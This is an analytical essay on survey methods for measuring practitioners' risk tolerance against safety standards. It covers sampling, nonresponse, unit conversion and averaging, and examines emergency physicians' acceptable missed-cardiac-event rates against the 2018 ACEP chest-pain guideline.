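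The strictest test is whether practitioners' decisions match the risk limits they state. If a doctor says she would send home patients with a risk of up to 50 in 10,000, she should discharge most patients whose calculated risk is well below that and keep most of those well above it in hospital. When her decisions don't match her answer, the question may be at fault, but she may also misjudge her patients' risks or have no free beds. Like any study of real decisions, this test therefore needs records of her risk estimates and the options she had.

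## Sampling practitioners and comparing their answers with a standard

Even with a well-tested question, the measured gap between the risk practitioners accept and the standard is misleading if the respondents are not the people the standard governs, or if their answers and the standard are in different units. Either mistake can introduce an error larger than the true gap.

### Who counts as a practitioner

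The researcher should write down who belongs to the population before drawing a sample. "Emergency physicians" could mean everyone with the specialist qualification, everyone who worked an emergency shift last year, or everyone who can send a chest pain patient home without asking a senior colleague. The last definition suits a comparison with a discharge guideline, because those physicians apply it.

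The definition of the population also needs a date. *Standard Definitions* (2023), the reporting rules of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), uses a "status day". Only doctors practising on that day belong to the population, including any who retire the next day.

A survey can also study organisations instead of people. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025) covers surveys of institutions such as hospitals, and refers researchers who survey individual doctors to the general rules. A chief engineer who answers for her firm is reporting a policy, so her answer shouldn't be averaged with the tolerances that engineers report for themselves.

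### Drawing names from a list

Licensed professions keep registers of their members, so researchers can draw samples in which every member has a known chance of selection. *The prospective effects of workplace violence on physicians' job satisfaction* drew a random sample of 5,000 names, about 30% of the profession, from a database of all licensed physicians in Finland. Weaver, Beebe and Rockwood (2019), in *The impact of survey mode on the response rate*, used the Minnesota medical board's list of licence holders.

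AI developers need no licence, so researchers have to build their own list of people to sample. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a survey of AI researchers and the public, collected the email addresses of people who had published at leading machine learning conferences in 2022. Such a list leaves out company staff who build models but don't publish.

An employer's staff list is more complete, but it represents only that employer. Suppose a firm has 400 engineers, 20 of whom sign off designs, and the researcher can afford 100 questionnaires. A simple random sample would include about five of the 20. A better sample would include all 20 and a random 80 of the other 380. Each of the 80 would then count as 4.75 people in any figure for the whole firm.

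### Refusal and silence

Most people who don't take part in a survey never say why. *The Swedish HealthPhys Study* invited 7,200 physicians, 501 of whom replied that they had not worked as a physician in Sweden in the past year. Of the remaining 6,699 physicians, 2,761 (41.2%) filled in the questionnaire, 25 declined, and 3,821 did not respond.

Response rates vary widely. The Finnish survey reached 57% in 2006 after two reminders, and Weaver and colleagues got 18.6%, with no significant difference between postal and online questionnaires. Of the AI researchers invited to take part in the survey for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 6.2% did. The invitation mentioned AI but not the specific topic, so few people can have joined because of strong views on consciousness.

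A response rate also depends on whether people with bad addresses are counted. *United States Physician Preferences Regarding Healthcare Financing Options* reports 248 responses from a sample of 2,225 physicians, a rate of 11.1%, or 26.7% after removing incorrect and unverifiable addresses. Under AAPOR's rules, a returned letter to a named person means that the researcher hasn't located them, and does not make them ineligible. The lower rate is therefore safer to quote, along with the counts used to calculate it.

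A low response rate does harm only if the people who respond would answer differently from those who don't. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, start from a standard formula for the bias in an average:

bias = Cov(*Y*, π) / π̄

Here *Y* is a person's answer, π is that person's chance of responding, π̄ is the average of those chances, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far *Y* and π rise and fall together. Suppose half of a profession is stricter than the guideline. If 40% of the strict half and 20% of the others respond, two thirds of the respondents will be strict, which is 17 percentage points too high. If 10% of each half respond, there is no bias, even though the overall response rate is 10% instead of 30%.

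The evidence on how often nonresponse biases survey results is mixed. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse and bias, but a later meta-analysis of 69 papers found that bias was larger where response rates were lower. Jabkowski and colleagues found that response rates fell across 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020 without any increase in bias. However, they measured bias by respondents' sex, so their result is weak evidence about bias in attitudes to risk.

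*Smartphone Use and Security Challenges in Hospitals*, a survey of German residents, cites research suggesting that this bias is smaller in physician surveys because physicians resemble one another. This is weak reassurance for a study of risk tolerance, because the California physicians in Natsui and colleagues' study differed about fivefold in how often they admitted similar patients.

*International health policy survey in 11 countries* describes two ways to check for nonresponse bias. The researcher can compare respondents with nonrespondents on facts in the original list, such as age and specialty, or try to interview some of the nonrespondents. In a tolerance study, the researcher could phone 30 randomly chosen nonrespondents and ask only the main question, but this works only if most of them answer.

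If some groups responded less than others, the analyst can weight each answer by one divided by its group's response rate, as *Demographic differences between health care workers who did or did not respond* suggests for hospital staff. If 50% of nurses and 25% of doctors respond, a nurse's answer counts as 2 and a doctor's as 4. Weighting can't correct for differences between people in the same group who respond and those who don't. The National Research Council gives the example of surveys about volunteering, which volunteers are more likely to answer. This is true even within demographic groups, so the usual weights don't remove the error. Similarly, cautious doctors may be more willing than other doctors of the same age and specialty to fill in a questionnaire about safety.

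Working out the worst case shows how much non-response could affect the result. If 60 of a profession's 100 members respond and 24 of them are stricter than the standard, the share of the whole profession that is stricter could be anywhere from 24% to 64%. It would be 24% if none of the other 40 members are stricter, and 64% if all of them are.

If a practitioner refuses to take part, researchers should not substitute a more willing colleague. AAPOR requires them to report any substitution, because nobody knows what chance the substitute had of being selected. Someone who refuses because they object to putting a number on acceptable deaths may hold a view that the study would miss if a colleague answered instead.

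### Conferences, networks and snowballs

When no list of practitioners exists, researchers often survey people at a conference, and its topic affects who is in the sample. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a reader pointed out that people who think advanced AI is far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders. People who call themselves AI ethicists are also unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". Respondents from such an event will probably tolerate less risk than the field as a whole.

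The conference programme can also change the answers. When Kestin and Soares surveyed their Harvard audience before and after the roughly hour-long event, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, so practitioners may be harder to sway, but ten is a small number. A researcher who has to recruit respondents at a conference should hand out the questionnaire before the first talk.

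Sampling several groups shows how much the choice of venue matters. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that sampled a philosophy conference, two conferences about human-level AI, a Greek association of published AI researchers and a list of 100 authors. If such groups give similar answers, the venue probably matters little.

Researchers' own contacts tend to resemble the researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited interviewees at a conference on safe and ethical AI and through professional networks. It lists as limitations that industry researchers were underrepresented and that people who volunteered for an interview about research with human participants probably already favoured such research.

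In a snowball sample, participants refer the researcher to other people. For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study of how European AI developers see privacy risks, researchers approached more than 150 people on LinkedIn, exchanged emails with 45 and interviewed 17. Another eight interviewees were personal contacts or referrals. This is a reasonable way to collect the range of reasons people give, but percentages from such a sample mean little.

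Colleagues who refer one another may also share habits, so each additional person adds less information. If people come in groups of *m* and the correlation within groups is *r*, a sample of *n* people gives about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, two hundred doctors, 20 from each of ten hospitals, give about as much information as 69 independent doctors. The same formula applies when whole hospitals are sampled at random.

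Large online samples, like small ones, can be unrepresentative. *Ambient AI in primary care* recruited British general practitioners through Doctors.net.uk, a network that about two thirds of the country's doctors belong to, and balanced the sample by region. It still calls this a convenience sample that may include too many digitally engaged doctors. AAPOR advises against quoting a "response rate" for samples like this, because a high one would not mean a lower risk of bias.

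### Answers an employer might see

An engineer who thinks her manager may read her answer has a good reason to write down the company's limit. The measured gap then moves towards 1, and the study finds agreement that may not exist.

How a questionnaire is distributed can put pressure on respondents. In *The development and validation of the Chinese safety climate scale*, department managers sent out the link, much as they would assign any other task. Most of the average scores were high, and the researchers suspect that employees felt obliged to respond and didn't fully trust the survey's anonymity.

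*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses further reasons why staff at AI companies might censor themselves in front of outside reviewers. Evidence that a company knew of a danger and did nothing could establish negligence in court, and employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may fear breaching them. A survey question such as "What chance of a serious accident would you accept at release?" could raise both worries.

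Some evidence suggests that people will trust a survey from outside their company. In *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a survey of the AI community, only 39 of 796 participants withheld their employer's name. But the 796 don't include anyone who distrusted the survey enough to ignore it.

Leaving out names does not guarantee anonymity. *Assessment of Safety Culture at a Veterinary Teaching Hospital* asked for each person's role and years of service. The study's ethics board classed the survey as confidential instead of anonymous because those answers together could identify someone. If only one engineer in a firm has worked on dams for over 20 years, readers can identify her risk tolerance from a table by specialty and experience. Researchers can use broad categories, keep the raw data away from the employer and leave out any cell with fewer than five people.

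A coin toss can keep answers to a very sensitive question private. Each engineer tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise truthfully answers the question "Would you accept more risk than the company's limit?" A "yes" then doesn't reveal any individual's true answer. If 65% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin, so the true share is about (65 − 50) × 2 = 30%. This method needs a much larger sample because the coin adds noise.

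### Putting both numbers in the same units

Take a guideline that allows a 1% miss rate, and a doctor who sends home 300 chest pain patients a year. She should expect 300 × 0.01 = 3 misses. The chance of no misses at all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one is 95%. (This assumes that one miss doesn't make another more likely.) Three colleagues with the same number of patients might express their tolerances in different ways:

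| Stated tolerance | Equivalent miss rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "1 in 100 patients" | 1% | 1 |
| "No more than one miss a year, on average" | 0.33% | 0.33 |
| "No more than a 5% chance of missing anyone this year" | 0.017% | 0.017 |

The third doctor may not realise that she is asking for a miss rate almost 60 times lower than the guideline's. A researcher can show her the converted figure and ask whether she means it.

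Structural engineers often state targets as a reliability index, β. The failure probability is Φ(−β), which a spreadsheet calculates with NORM.S.DIST(−β, TRUE). For a β of 3.8 over 50 years, it is about 7 in 100,000. Dividing by 50 gives an average of roughly 1.4 in a million a year, though a bridge that slowly corrodes is more likely to fail in the later years.

The reference period is easy to overlook because β has no units. *Target Reliability*, a set of proposals from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), gives a β of 4.2 for the most common design situation. This value is for one year and corresponds to a failure probability of about 13 in a million. A β of 3.8 over 50 years is stricter despite the lower number, because it allows only about a ninth of that probability per year. The committee's values also exclude failures due to human error, so they are not comparable with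 an engineer's tolerance for collapse from any cause.

Converting a risk per hour into a yearly risk requires knowing the number of hours. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, says that a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. At exactly that rate, the yearly risk is 0.02 in a million for a passenger who flies 20 hours, 3 in a million for an airliner that flies 3,000 hours, and about 1,500 in a million for a fleet of 500 such airliners. An engineer who accepts a risk of "one in a million a year" is therefore stricter than this rate if she means an airliner or the fleet, but laxer if she means a passenger.

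The relevant exposure may also be the time between inspections. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault arises 4 times per million hours and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours. The resulting probability of 4 in 1,000 exceeds the agency's limit of 1 in 1,000 for such faults. Checking the part every 200 hours would bring it within the limit.

### One component or the whole system

Standards often limit the risk from one part, while people tend to think about the whole aircraft or building. The FAA's figure of 1 in a billion per flight hour comes from the British rules for Concorde, which allowed 1 in 10 million for all catastrophic system failures together. The British regulator assumed there were at most 100 possible failures of this kind and gave each an equal share.

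Suppose an engineer says she would accept a 1 in 10 million chance per hour of losing an aircraft to a system failure. She agrees exactly with the reasoning behind the limit of 1 in a billion, even though her figure is 100 times higher, because the limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition and was derived by assuming about 100 such conditions per aircraft.

Multiplying by the number of parts works when failures are rare and any one of them is enough to cause the accident. Systems with backups need a different calculation. If two pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But one power cut could stop both, so the true figure may be far higher. Researchers can avoid these calculations by asking about the same part or system that the standard covers.

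Researchers should also check how precisely the standard applies its number. The FAA says that a result of up to three in a billion could still count as "on the order of" one in a billion, so an answer twice the standard's figure would not be a departure from it. Meeting the number is not enough, because the rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

### Analysing the answers

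Suppose eight engineers each state the highest yearly failure probability they would accept for a certain structure. Their answers are 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶ and 0. The code's limit for the same structure is 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000).

The median is 10⁻⁵, which equals the limit. The arithmetic mean is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 15 times the limit, and the first engineer accounts for 82% of it. A report could therefore conclude that engineers agree with the code if it used the median, or that they accept 15 times the risk the code allows if it used the mean.

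The median describes a typical engineer, while the mean can be used to estimate how many failures to expect if everyone built to their own tolerance. If each of the eight were responsible for 1,000 structures, we would expect about 1.2 failures a year, one of them among the first engineer's structures. At the code's limit, we would expect 0.08. A regulator concerned with public safety therefore has reason to care about the mean, although one engineer's answer largely determines it.

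For tolerances that span several powers of ten, the usual alternative is the geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the answers (here −3 to −6) and converting back. Zero has no logarithm, however, and the result depends on what the analyst does about it:

| Summary of the eight answers | Value | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 |
| Median | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
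| Geometric mean, leaving out the zero | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 |
| Geometric mean, replacing the zero with 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Geometric mean, replacing the zero with 10⁻¹² | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.24 |
| Interval regression, treating the zero as "below 10⁻⁶" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 |

Depending on which tiny number an analyst substitutes for a zero, the profession can seem to agree with the code or to be four times stricter. The median doesn't change as long as the zero means something below the limit. If the zero was a protest, the analyst should leave it out, and the median of the other seven answers is still 10⁻⁵.

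Interval regression avoids the invented number. It assumes that the logarithms of people's tolerances follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and finds the values that make the observed answers most likely. Someone whose tolerance lies between *a* and *b* contributes the probability

Φ((log *b* − μ)/σ) − Φ((log *a* − μ)/σ).

For a zero, the lower end is minus infinity, so the second term is 0. For a person who accepted every risk offered, the upper end is infinite, so the first term is 1.

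The same formula applies to answers from lists and threshold tasks. If an engineer accepts a risk of 10⁻⁵ and refuses 10⁻⁴, an analyst who wants a single figure should use the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, because the ordinary midpoint, 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, is closer to the riskier end on that scale.

Eight answers leave the profession's median very uncertain. A simple confidence interval for the median runs from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, here from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. With eight people drawn at random, such an interval contains the profession's median at least 93% of the time. The typical engineer could therefore be ten times stricter than the code or ten times laxer. If answers vary as much as these do, estimating the geometric mean to within a factor of two would require about 55 engineers.

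The interval shrinks when the sample is a large part of the profession. Surveying 60 people out of 100 cuts the margin of error by about a third. If the eight engineers are the firm's whole department, the survey has no sampling error for the department, although the engineers might still give different answers next month.

A study should also report how many people fall on each side of the standard. Here three engineers are stricter than the code, two match it and three are laxer, so 37.5% are stricter, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 76%. Matches need their own category because many people choose round numbers and limits are often round too. Counting the two matches as "at least as strict" would raise the share to 62.5%. If people answer with intervals, anyone whose interval contains the limit belongs in a fourth category, "can't tell".

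### What to report

*Surveys in clinical research* recommends CROSS, a general checklist for survey reports, as an alternative to the older SURGE and CHERRIES guidelines. A panel of experts agreed on its 40 items through a Delphi process, according to *Co-developing a survey on public understanding of sustainable clinical research*. One item, reproduced in *Educational approaches to the relationship between cervical adjusting and risk*, asks how often the researchers pretested the questionnaire and on whom. A study of risk tolerance should add the following:

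- the full question, including the harm, the period, the alternative and every answer option
- the population, its status day and the list or venue that supplied the names
- the number of people invited, ineligible, refusing, silent and responding
- who sent the questionnaire, and whether an employer could see the answers
- the standard's exact wording, date and scope, and whether it covers a component or a system
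- each conversion, with the exposure or number of cases it assumes
- the median with its confidence interval, and any mean, labelled arithmetic or geometric
- the number of zeros and protests, and the results with and without them
- the number of people stricter than the standard, matching it, laxer than it and impossible to place
- the anonymised answers themselves, if nobody could work out who gave them

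## Medicine: the missed diagnoses clinicians accept and the rates guidelines allow

In its 2018 guideline, the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) described a 1% to 2% rate of missed major adverse cardiac events (MACE) within 30 days as acceptable. At a conference earlier that year, the median rate clinicians accepted was 0.25%, which is four to eight times stricter. But the two figures may not cover the same events or patients.

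### The decision to discharge

Some heart attacks show clearly on the first heart tracing (ECG), and those patients go straight to treatment. The ACEP policy covers adults with suspicious symptoms whose first ECG does not clearly show a heart attack. An ECG can look normal even when an artery is partly blocked, so doctors also measure troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from dying heart muscle.

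ALiEM's *ACEP Clinical Policy 2018*, a guide for emergency doctors, works through the case of a 63-year-old man whose pain began six hours ago and stopped before he arrived. His ECG, chest X-ray and first troponin test are all reassuring. His HEART score, the sum of points for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, is 3, which counts as low risk. After a second negative troponin test two or three hours later, he can go home and see his own doctor in a week or two.

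*Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a summary of recommendations from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) policy, gives an expected rate of major adverse cardiac events of 0% to 2% for patients with low risk scores. ACEP also advises against routinely ordering further heart tests before discharging these patients.

None of these recommendations includes a number for an acceptable miss rate. The 1% to 2% figure comes from a passage on risk tolerance in the full policy. ACEP (2018) supports it with a calculated test threshold of about 2%, the risk below which further testing does more harm than good, and with the statement that "the majority of patients and providers would agree" with the figure. Surveys can test this claim about opinion.

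The policy's lead author, Tomaszewski, seems to have thought doctors were stricter than this. His slides, *ACEP Clinical Policy*, label 0% as what doctors really want, 1% as what they accept, 2% as the approximate test threshold and 5% as what some patients accept. ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2018) likewise reports that most emergency physicians aim for less than 1%, and that the committee thought 2% was more realistic. Jerry Jones, a physician, commented under the article that every emergency doctor should strive for 0%, even if it is unattainable, because aiming for 2% would only produce a higher rate.

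### What clinicians answered in 2018

ACEP cited a survey by Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013), *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, which asked physicians about patients leaving the emergency department. According to ACEP, 1,029 physicians took part and 82% would accept a miss rate of at most 1%. At most 18% would therefore have accepted 2%, so the upper end of ACEP's range had little support among the physicians surveyed.

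Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues reused the last question from that survey at a 2018 conference in Las Vegas (*Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, 2021). Of 1,391 people attending in person or online, 985 downloaded the conference app, 547 started the survey and 509 finished it. About two thirds of the 509 were fully qualified physicians, and the rest were mostly trainees, physician assistants and nurses. Most worked in the United States (78%) or Canada (13%), and 94% worked mainly in emergency departments.

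They had to say what "level of possibly missed major adverse cardiac event (MACE) within 30 days" they considered "acceptable to allow discharge and cessation of investigation" when a patient arrives with symptoms suggesting acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart). A note explained that most of these events are heart attacks of the kind that lacks the classic ECG sign. It added that a small but significant number are deaths, cardiac arrests, cardiogenic shock or dangerous heart rhythms. Respondents were to imagine an average fit person of about 50 to 60 with no significant health issues. They chose one of eight options:

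| Acceptable rate of missed MACE | People | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 72 | 14% | 14% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 169 | 33% | 47% |
| 0.25% (1 in 400) | 51 | 10% | 57% |
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | 67 | 13% | 71% |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 118 | 23% | 94% |
| 2% (1 in 50) | 30 | 6% | Over 99% |
| 4% (1 in 25) | 2 | Under 1% | 100% |
| 5% (1 in 20) | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The median is 0.25% and the mean is about 0.49%, but neither is a typical answer. Responses cluster at 0.1% and 1%, and only one respondent in ten chose 0.25%. The clusters may reflect two groups of clinicians, or just a preference for round numbers such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The median is also sensitive to a small number of responses. If 14 of the 509 respondents had chosen 0.1% instead of 0.25%, the median would have been 0.1%.

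Altogether, 71% chose a rate below 1%. Only 29% accepted 1% or more, and 6% accepted 2% or more, so neither end of ACEP's 1% to 2% range came close to majority support in this sample, despite ACEP's claim about what most providers would accept. The survey came before the policy, so the clinicians were not responding to it.

The respondents were not a random sample, though. People who travel to a conference, download its app and answer a survey may be more cautious or better informed than their colleagues. The share of all attendees who would accept only a rate below 1% could be anywhere from 26%, if everyone who didn't finish the survey would have accepted 1% or more, to 89%, if none of them would have.

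### The missing price of safety

Weinstock and colleagues' question included no downside to further investigation, so respondents could choose 0.01% without giving anything up. The researchers were surprised by how low the answers were, and they point out that admitting all these patients would cause significant harm. They cite an estimate that 1 in 164 hospital patients (0.6%) suffers a preventable harm that contributes to their death, which is more than twice the median risk that the clinicians would accept from discharge. However, the estimate covers hospital patients in general, many of whom are much sicker than a fit 55-year-old who stays overnight for tests.

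Another of their figures, from a study that Weinstock led, is closer to the case in the question. Among 7,266 patients admitted with chest pain after two negative troponin tests, a reassuring ECG and reassuring vital signs, only four had a heart attack or a life-threatening heart rhythm, or died, during their stay. That is about 1 in 1,800, so admission could have prevented very little harm. Someone who read both figures before answering might well accept a higher risk at home. By the decision-threshold formula, a limit of 0.25% means treating a missed event as about 400 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The question did not prompt respondents to consider whether they believed that.

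The list of options also had no box for "don't know", and it had no zero, so anyone who shared Jones's view had to choose 0.01%. The question was about an acceptable level, not the highest acceptable level. Most people probably understood it as a maximum, but a clinician who would tolerate 1% could truthfully tick 0.1%.

### Did the policy change anyone's mind?

Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, repeated the survey at the same conference in 2021, three years after the policy came out. Of the respondents, 50% chose a miss rate of 0.01% or 0.1%, compared with 47% in 2018, and 31% chose 1% or 2%, compared with 29%. The researchers found no change.

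The survey could easily have missed an effect of the ACEP policy. Only 126 of the 2,187 people who attended online responded. With samples of this size, the two-point rise in the share choosing 1% or 2% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 11. The mix of respondents also changed: Americans made up 78% of the first sample but only about half of the second, and ACEP writes its policies for Americans. No one asked the respondents whether they had read the policy.

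The wording may also have differed. Samuels and colleagues describe the question as identical, but the version they print lacks the description of the patient and the note on which events count. If respondents didn't see those lines in 2021, they could more easily have imagined a different harm.

### Objections to the question

Grock, Celedon and Hsiao (2021) criticised the 2018 survey in a letter to the journal that published it. They objected to the word "missed" because it implies that the doctor is at fault, and few doctors would admit to being comfortable with missing a serious diagnosis. It also brings lawsuits to mind. (Fear of being sued does lead to some admissions, and a New York survey that NEJM Journal Watch summarises tried to measure how many.)

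The 2022 paper, which Weinstock co-wrote, comes closest to a reply. It concedes that "missed" may suggest litigation and poor practice, and that a missed MACE does not necessarily mean a bad outcome for the patient. Both sides accept that the word could have lowered respondents' answers, but neither has measured by how much. An inexpensive split-ballot experiment could measure the effect by asking half of the respondents about "missed MACE" and the other half about "MACE after discharge".

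Grock and colleagues also doubt that the survey answers describe what clinicians do. The American Heart Association had recommended discharging low-risk patients years before the survey, and they find it hard to believe that clinicians were still admitting people with a 0.1% risk. Records of real decisions support their doubt. The California physicians in Natsui and colleagues' study kept only 14% of their chest pain patients, although about 1% of all the patients died or had a heart attack within 30 days. Doctors who applied a limit of 0.1% would probably have kept far more. The California physicians may have underestimated the risks, or doctors may report this limit on questionnaires but not apply it in practice.

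### Which events count as a miss

The letter's most important objection is to MACE itself, in which ACEP counts cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and revascularisation (a procedure to open or bypass a narrowed artery). Many patients have revascularisation as planned treatment for a long-standing condition, which Grock and colleagues argue makes MACE a poor measure of whether the emergency doctor missed anything.

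First10EM's *Stress Tests Part 1*, an article by the emergency physician Justin Morgenstern, shows how much the definition matters. One of the researchers who tested the HEART score gave him the details behind a published MACE rate for 870 low-risk patients:

| What counts as a miss | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any MACE | 15 | 1.7% |
| Heart attacks only | 9 | 1.0% |
| Heart attacks after the first day | 3 | 0.3% |

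Morgenstern leaves out first-day heart attacks because a second troponin test would presumably have caught them before the patient went home. The miss rate for the same 870 patients can therefore be near the top of ACEP's range or well below the bottom, depending on whether these heart attacks are counted.

This affects the gap because the note in the 2018 question listed heart attacks, deaths and other emergencies but not revascularisation. If respondents relied on the note, they were setting a limit for a narrower harm than ACEP's. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* provides figures for a rough conversion. Among 926 patients whom doctors sent home, the MACE rate was 2.2% when it included all procedures and significant artery narrowing, but 0.5% when it included only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures. Serious events were about a quarter of the total. If the same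 held for ACEP's patients, its 1% to 2% would correspond to a serious event rate of about 0.25% to 0.5%. The median clinician's limit would then fall within that range, and 53% of respondents would accept a rate at or above its lower end.

Morgenstern's figures give a smaller correction. Heart attacks were 9 of the 15 events there, so ACEP's range would become 0.6% to 1.2%. On that conversion, between 29% and 43% of respondents would accept the bottom of the range. (The uncertainty comes from the people who ticked 0.5%, whose limits could lie anywhere from 0.5% up to 1%.)

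So the definition could explain all or only part of the gap at the median, depending on the patients. It would explain none of it if the respondents ignored the note and assumed the usual meaning of MACE. Weinstock and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have understood the term in different ways. Until someone repeats the question with the procedures clearly included or excluded, the claim that doctors are four to eight times stricter than ACEP remains uncertain.

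### A percentage of which patients?

Miss rates also depend on the denominator. American doctors have long been taught that they miss 2% of heart attacks. The figure comes from a study of 10,689 patients with suspicious symptoms, 19 of whom had a heart attack that doctors diagnosed only after sending them home. As Morgenstern explains, the 2% is the share of heart attack patients whom doctors sent home. The 19 missed patients were about 0.2% of everyone who came in with symptoms.

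Suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital with chest pain and 100 of them have acute coronary syndrome. The doctors send 800 people home, including 2 of the 100 with the syndrome. They have missed 2% of the patients who have the condition, but only 0.25% of the patients they sent home have it. Two doctors could therefore give different miss rates for the same hospital.

This may help to explain why a survey in Boston had very different results. According to MDedge's *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain*, John Nagurney of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues interviewed 31 experienced emergency physicians at two Harvard-affiliated hospitals. They wanted to know whether doctors agreed with the 1% figure that had begun to appear in journals without evidence. Sixteen accepted an erroneous discharge rate of 1% to 2%, and another eight accepted 1% to 5%. At least 77% accepted a rate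 of 1% or more, compared with 29% at the Las Vegas conference. That difference is too large to be chance, even with only 31 people.

"Erroneous discharge" sounds at least as accusatory as "missed MACE", so blame in the wording is unlikely to explain why the Boston doctors accepted a higher rate. A different denominator might explain it. MDedge introduces the survey with the statistic that hospitals wrongly send home 2% to 4% of patients who have acute coronary syndrome. If the doctors were also thinking of a percentage of patients with the syndrome, their 1% to 2% would be a much smaller share of the patients they discharged.

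The samples also differed. The Boston doctors were senior staff and fellows at two teaching hospitals, while 65% of the conference respondents worked outside academic medicine and 36% had five years' experience or less. The Boston team interviewed many of the doctors again a few weeks later and averaged any answers that disagreed. Averaging gives a steadier figure for each doctor but hides how often their answers changed.

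ACEP's 2% test threshold applies to one patient, while a miss rate is an average over everyone sent home, so it is lower. A doctor who accepts a miss rate of 1% might therefore be applying the 2% threshold exactly.

### Other doctors and other methods

Giving doctors cases to judge is one way to avoid the argument about the word "missed". *ED Protocols Might Add to Liability Exposure of Low-risk Chest Pain* (2018) describes a study in which 208 emergency medicine residents and faculty judged the risk in several scenarios and decided whether to admit. They considered any probability of acute coronary syndrome above 1% enough to warrant admission. That threshold is four times the median from the conference and matches the bottom of ACEP's range. But the researchers concluded that models based on probability don't adequately describe how physicians decide, so the 1% may not be a limit doctors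 consciously apply.

In an earlier survey, emergency physicians at Christchurch Hospital in New Zealand had said that a risk of 2% or more was too high for discharge. Flaws (2009), in *Validation of the Shared Decision-Making Model*, then followed 96 patients whom the department had sent home. Three of them (3.1%) turned out to have acute coronary syndrome within 45 days. With so few patients, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 9%, so the result doesn't show that the doctors exceeded their limit.

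Flaws also had the doctors' risk estimates, which they had marked on a line from 0% to 100% before the blood test. These fit a 2% limit badly. Doctors had admitted some patients whose estimates, once Flaws adjusted them for the test result, were near 0%, and had sent home others whose adjusted estimates were as high as 52%. The adjustment was crude and lowered the estimates too little after a normal test, so the 52% deserves little weight. Still, the estimates made before the test averaged 47%, while only 16% of the patients had the condition. Flaws suggests that doctors sort patients into "safe to go home" and "not safe" and choose a suitable-sounding number afterwards. If so, we can infer little from a stated limit of 2% about which patients they will discharge.

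The best sample comes from a survey of Dutch GPs in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018). Of 1,000 GPs chosen at random and emailed, 313 completed it. For patients without typical symptoms, 34% would accept a 0.1% to 0.5% risk of missing acute coronary syndrome and 37% would accept 0.5% to 1%. These GPs resembled those on the national register in age, sex and location, so strict answers are not limited to clinicians who attend conferences. The results are only loosely comparable with ACEP's guideline, because GPs decide whether to refer a patient to hospital and usually have no troponin result.

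Harskamp and colleagues also asked the GPs how often they thought the diagnosis was missed in practice. The most common answer was 1% to 2.5%, higher than the risk most of them would accept. The GPs' current miss rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk they accept, since many of them believed they were already missing too many cases.

Unlike the conference surveys, the Dutch survey asked how many unnecessary referrals GPs would accept for each real case. The most common answer was 10 to 25, and three quarters of the GPs set a maximum of 50 or fewer. These limits can be consistent with the GPs' tolerance for misses, even though referring patients with a 0.5% risk means 199 unnecessary referrals for each real case. The ratio for all referrals is much lower because it includes patients at high risk. If 5% of chest pain patients have acute coronary syndrome, a GP who referred all of them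 would make only 19 unnecessary referrals per case.

Harskamp and colleagues think GPs relying on judgment alone could get their miss rate below 1% only by referring virtually everyone, which they call costly and undesirable. A GP might accept 19 unnecessary referrals per case and still refuse to send every patient with chest pain to hospital. A better question would give the total number of referrals that each miss rate requires.

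Decisions to admit low-risk patients are also hard to interpret because the doctor may believe that a patient's risk is higher than the score suggests. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* compares patients with low HEART scores whom clinicians admitted with those they sent home. After adjustment for age, score and several illnesses, the odds of a MACE within 30 days were about five times as high among the admitted patients. The clinicians had apparently noticed dangers that the score leaves out, although part of the difference may arise because admitted patients have more tests and may have more procedures that count as MACE. A doctor who overrides a low score may therefore tolerate at least as much risk as ACEP does.

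### What patients accept

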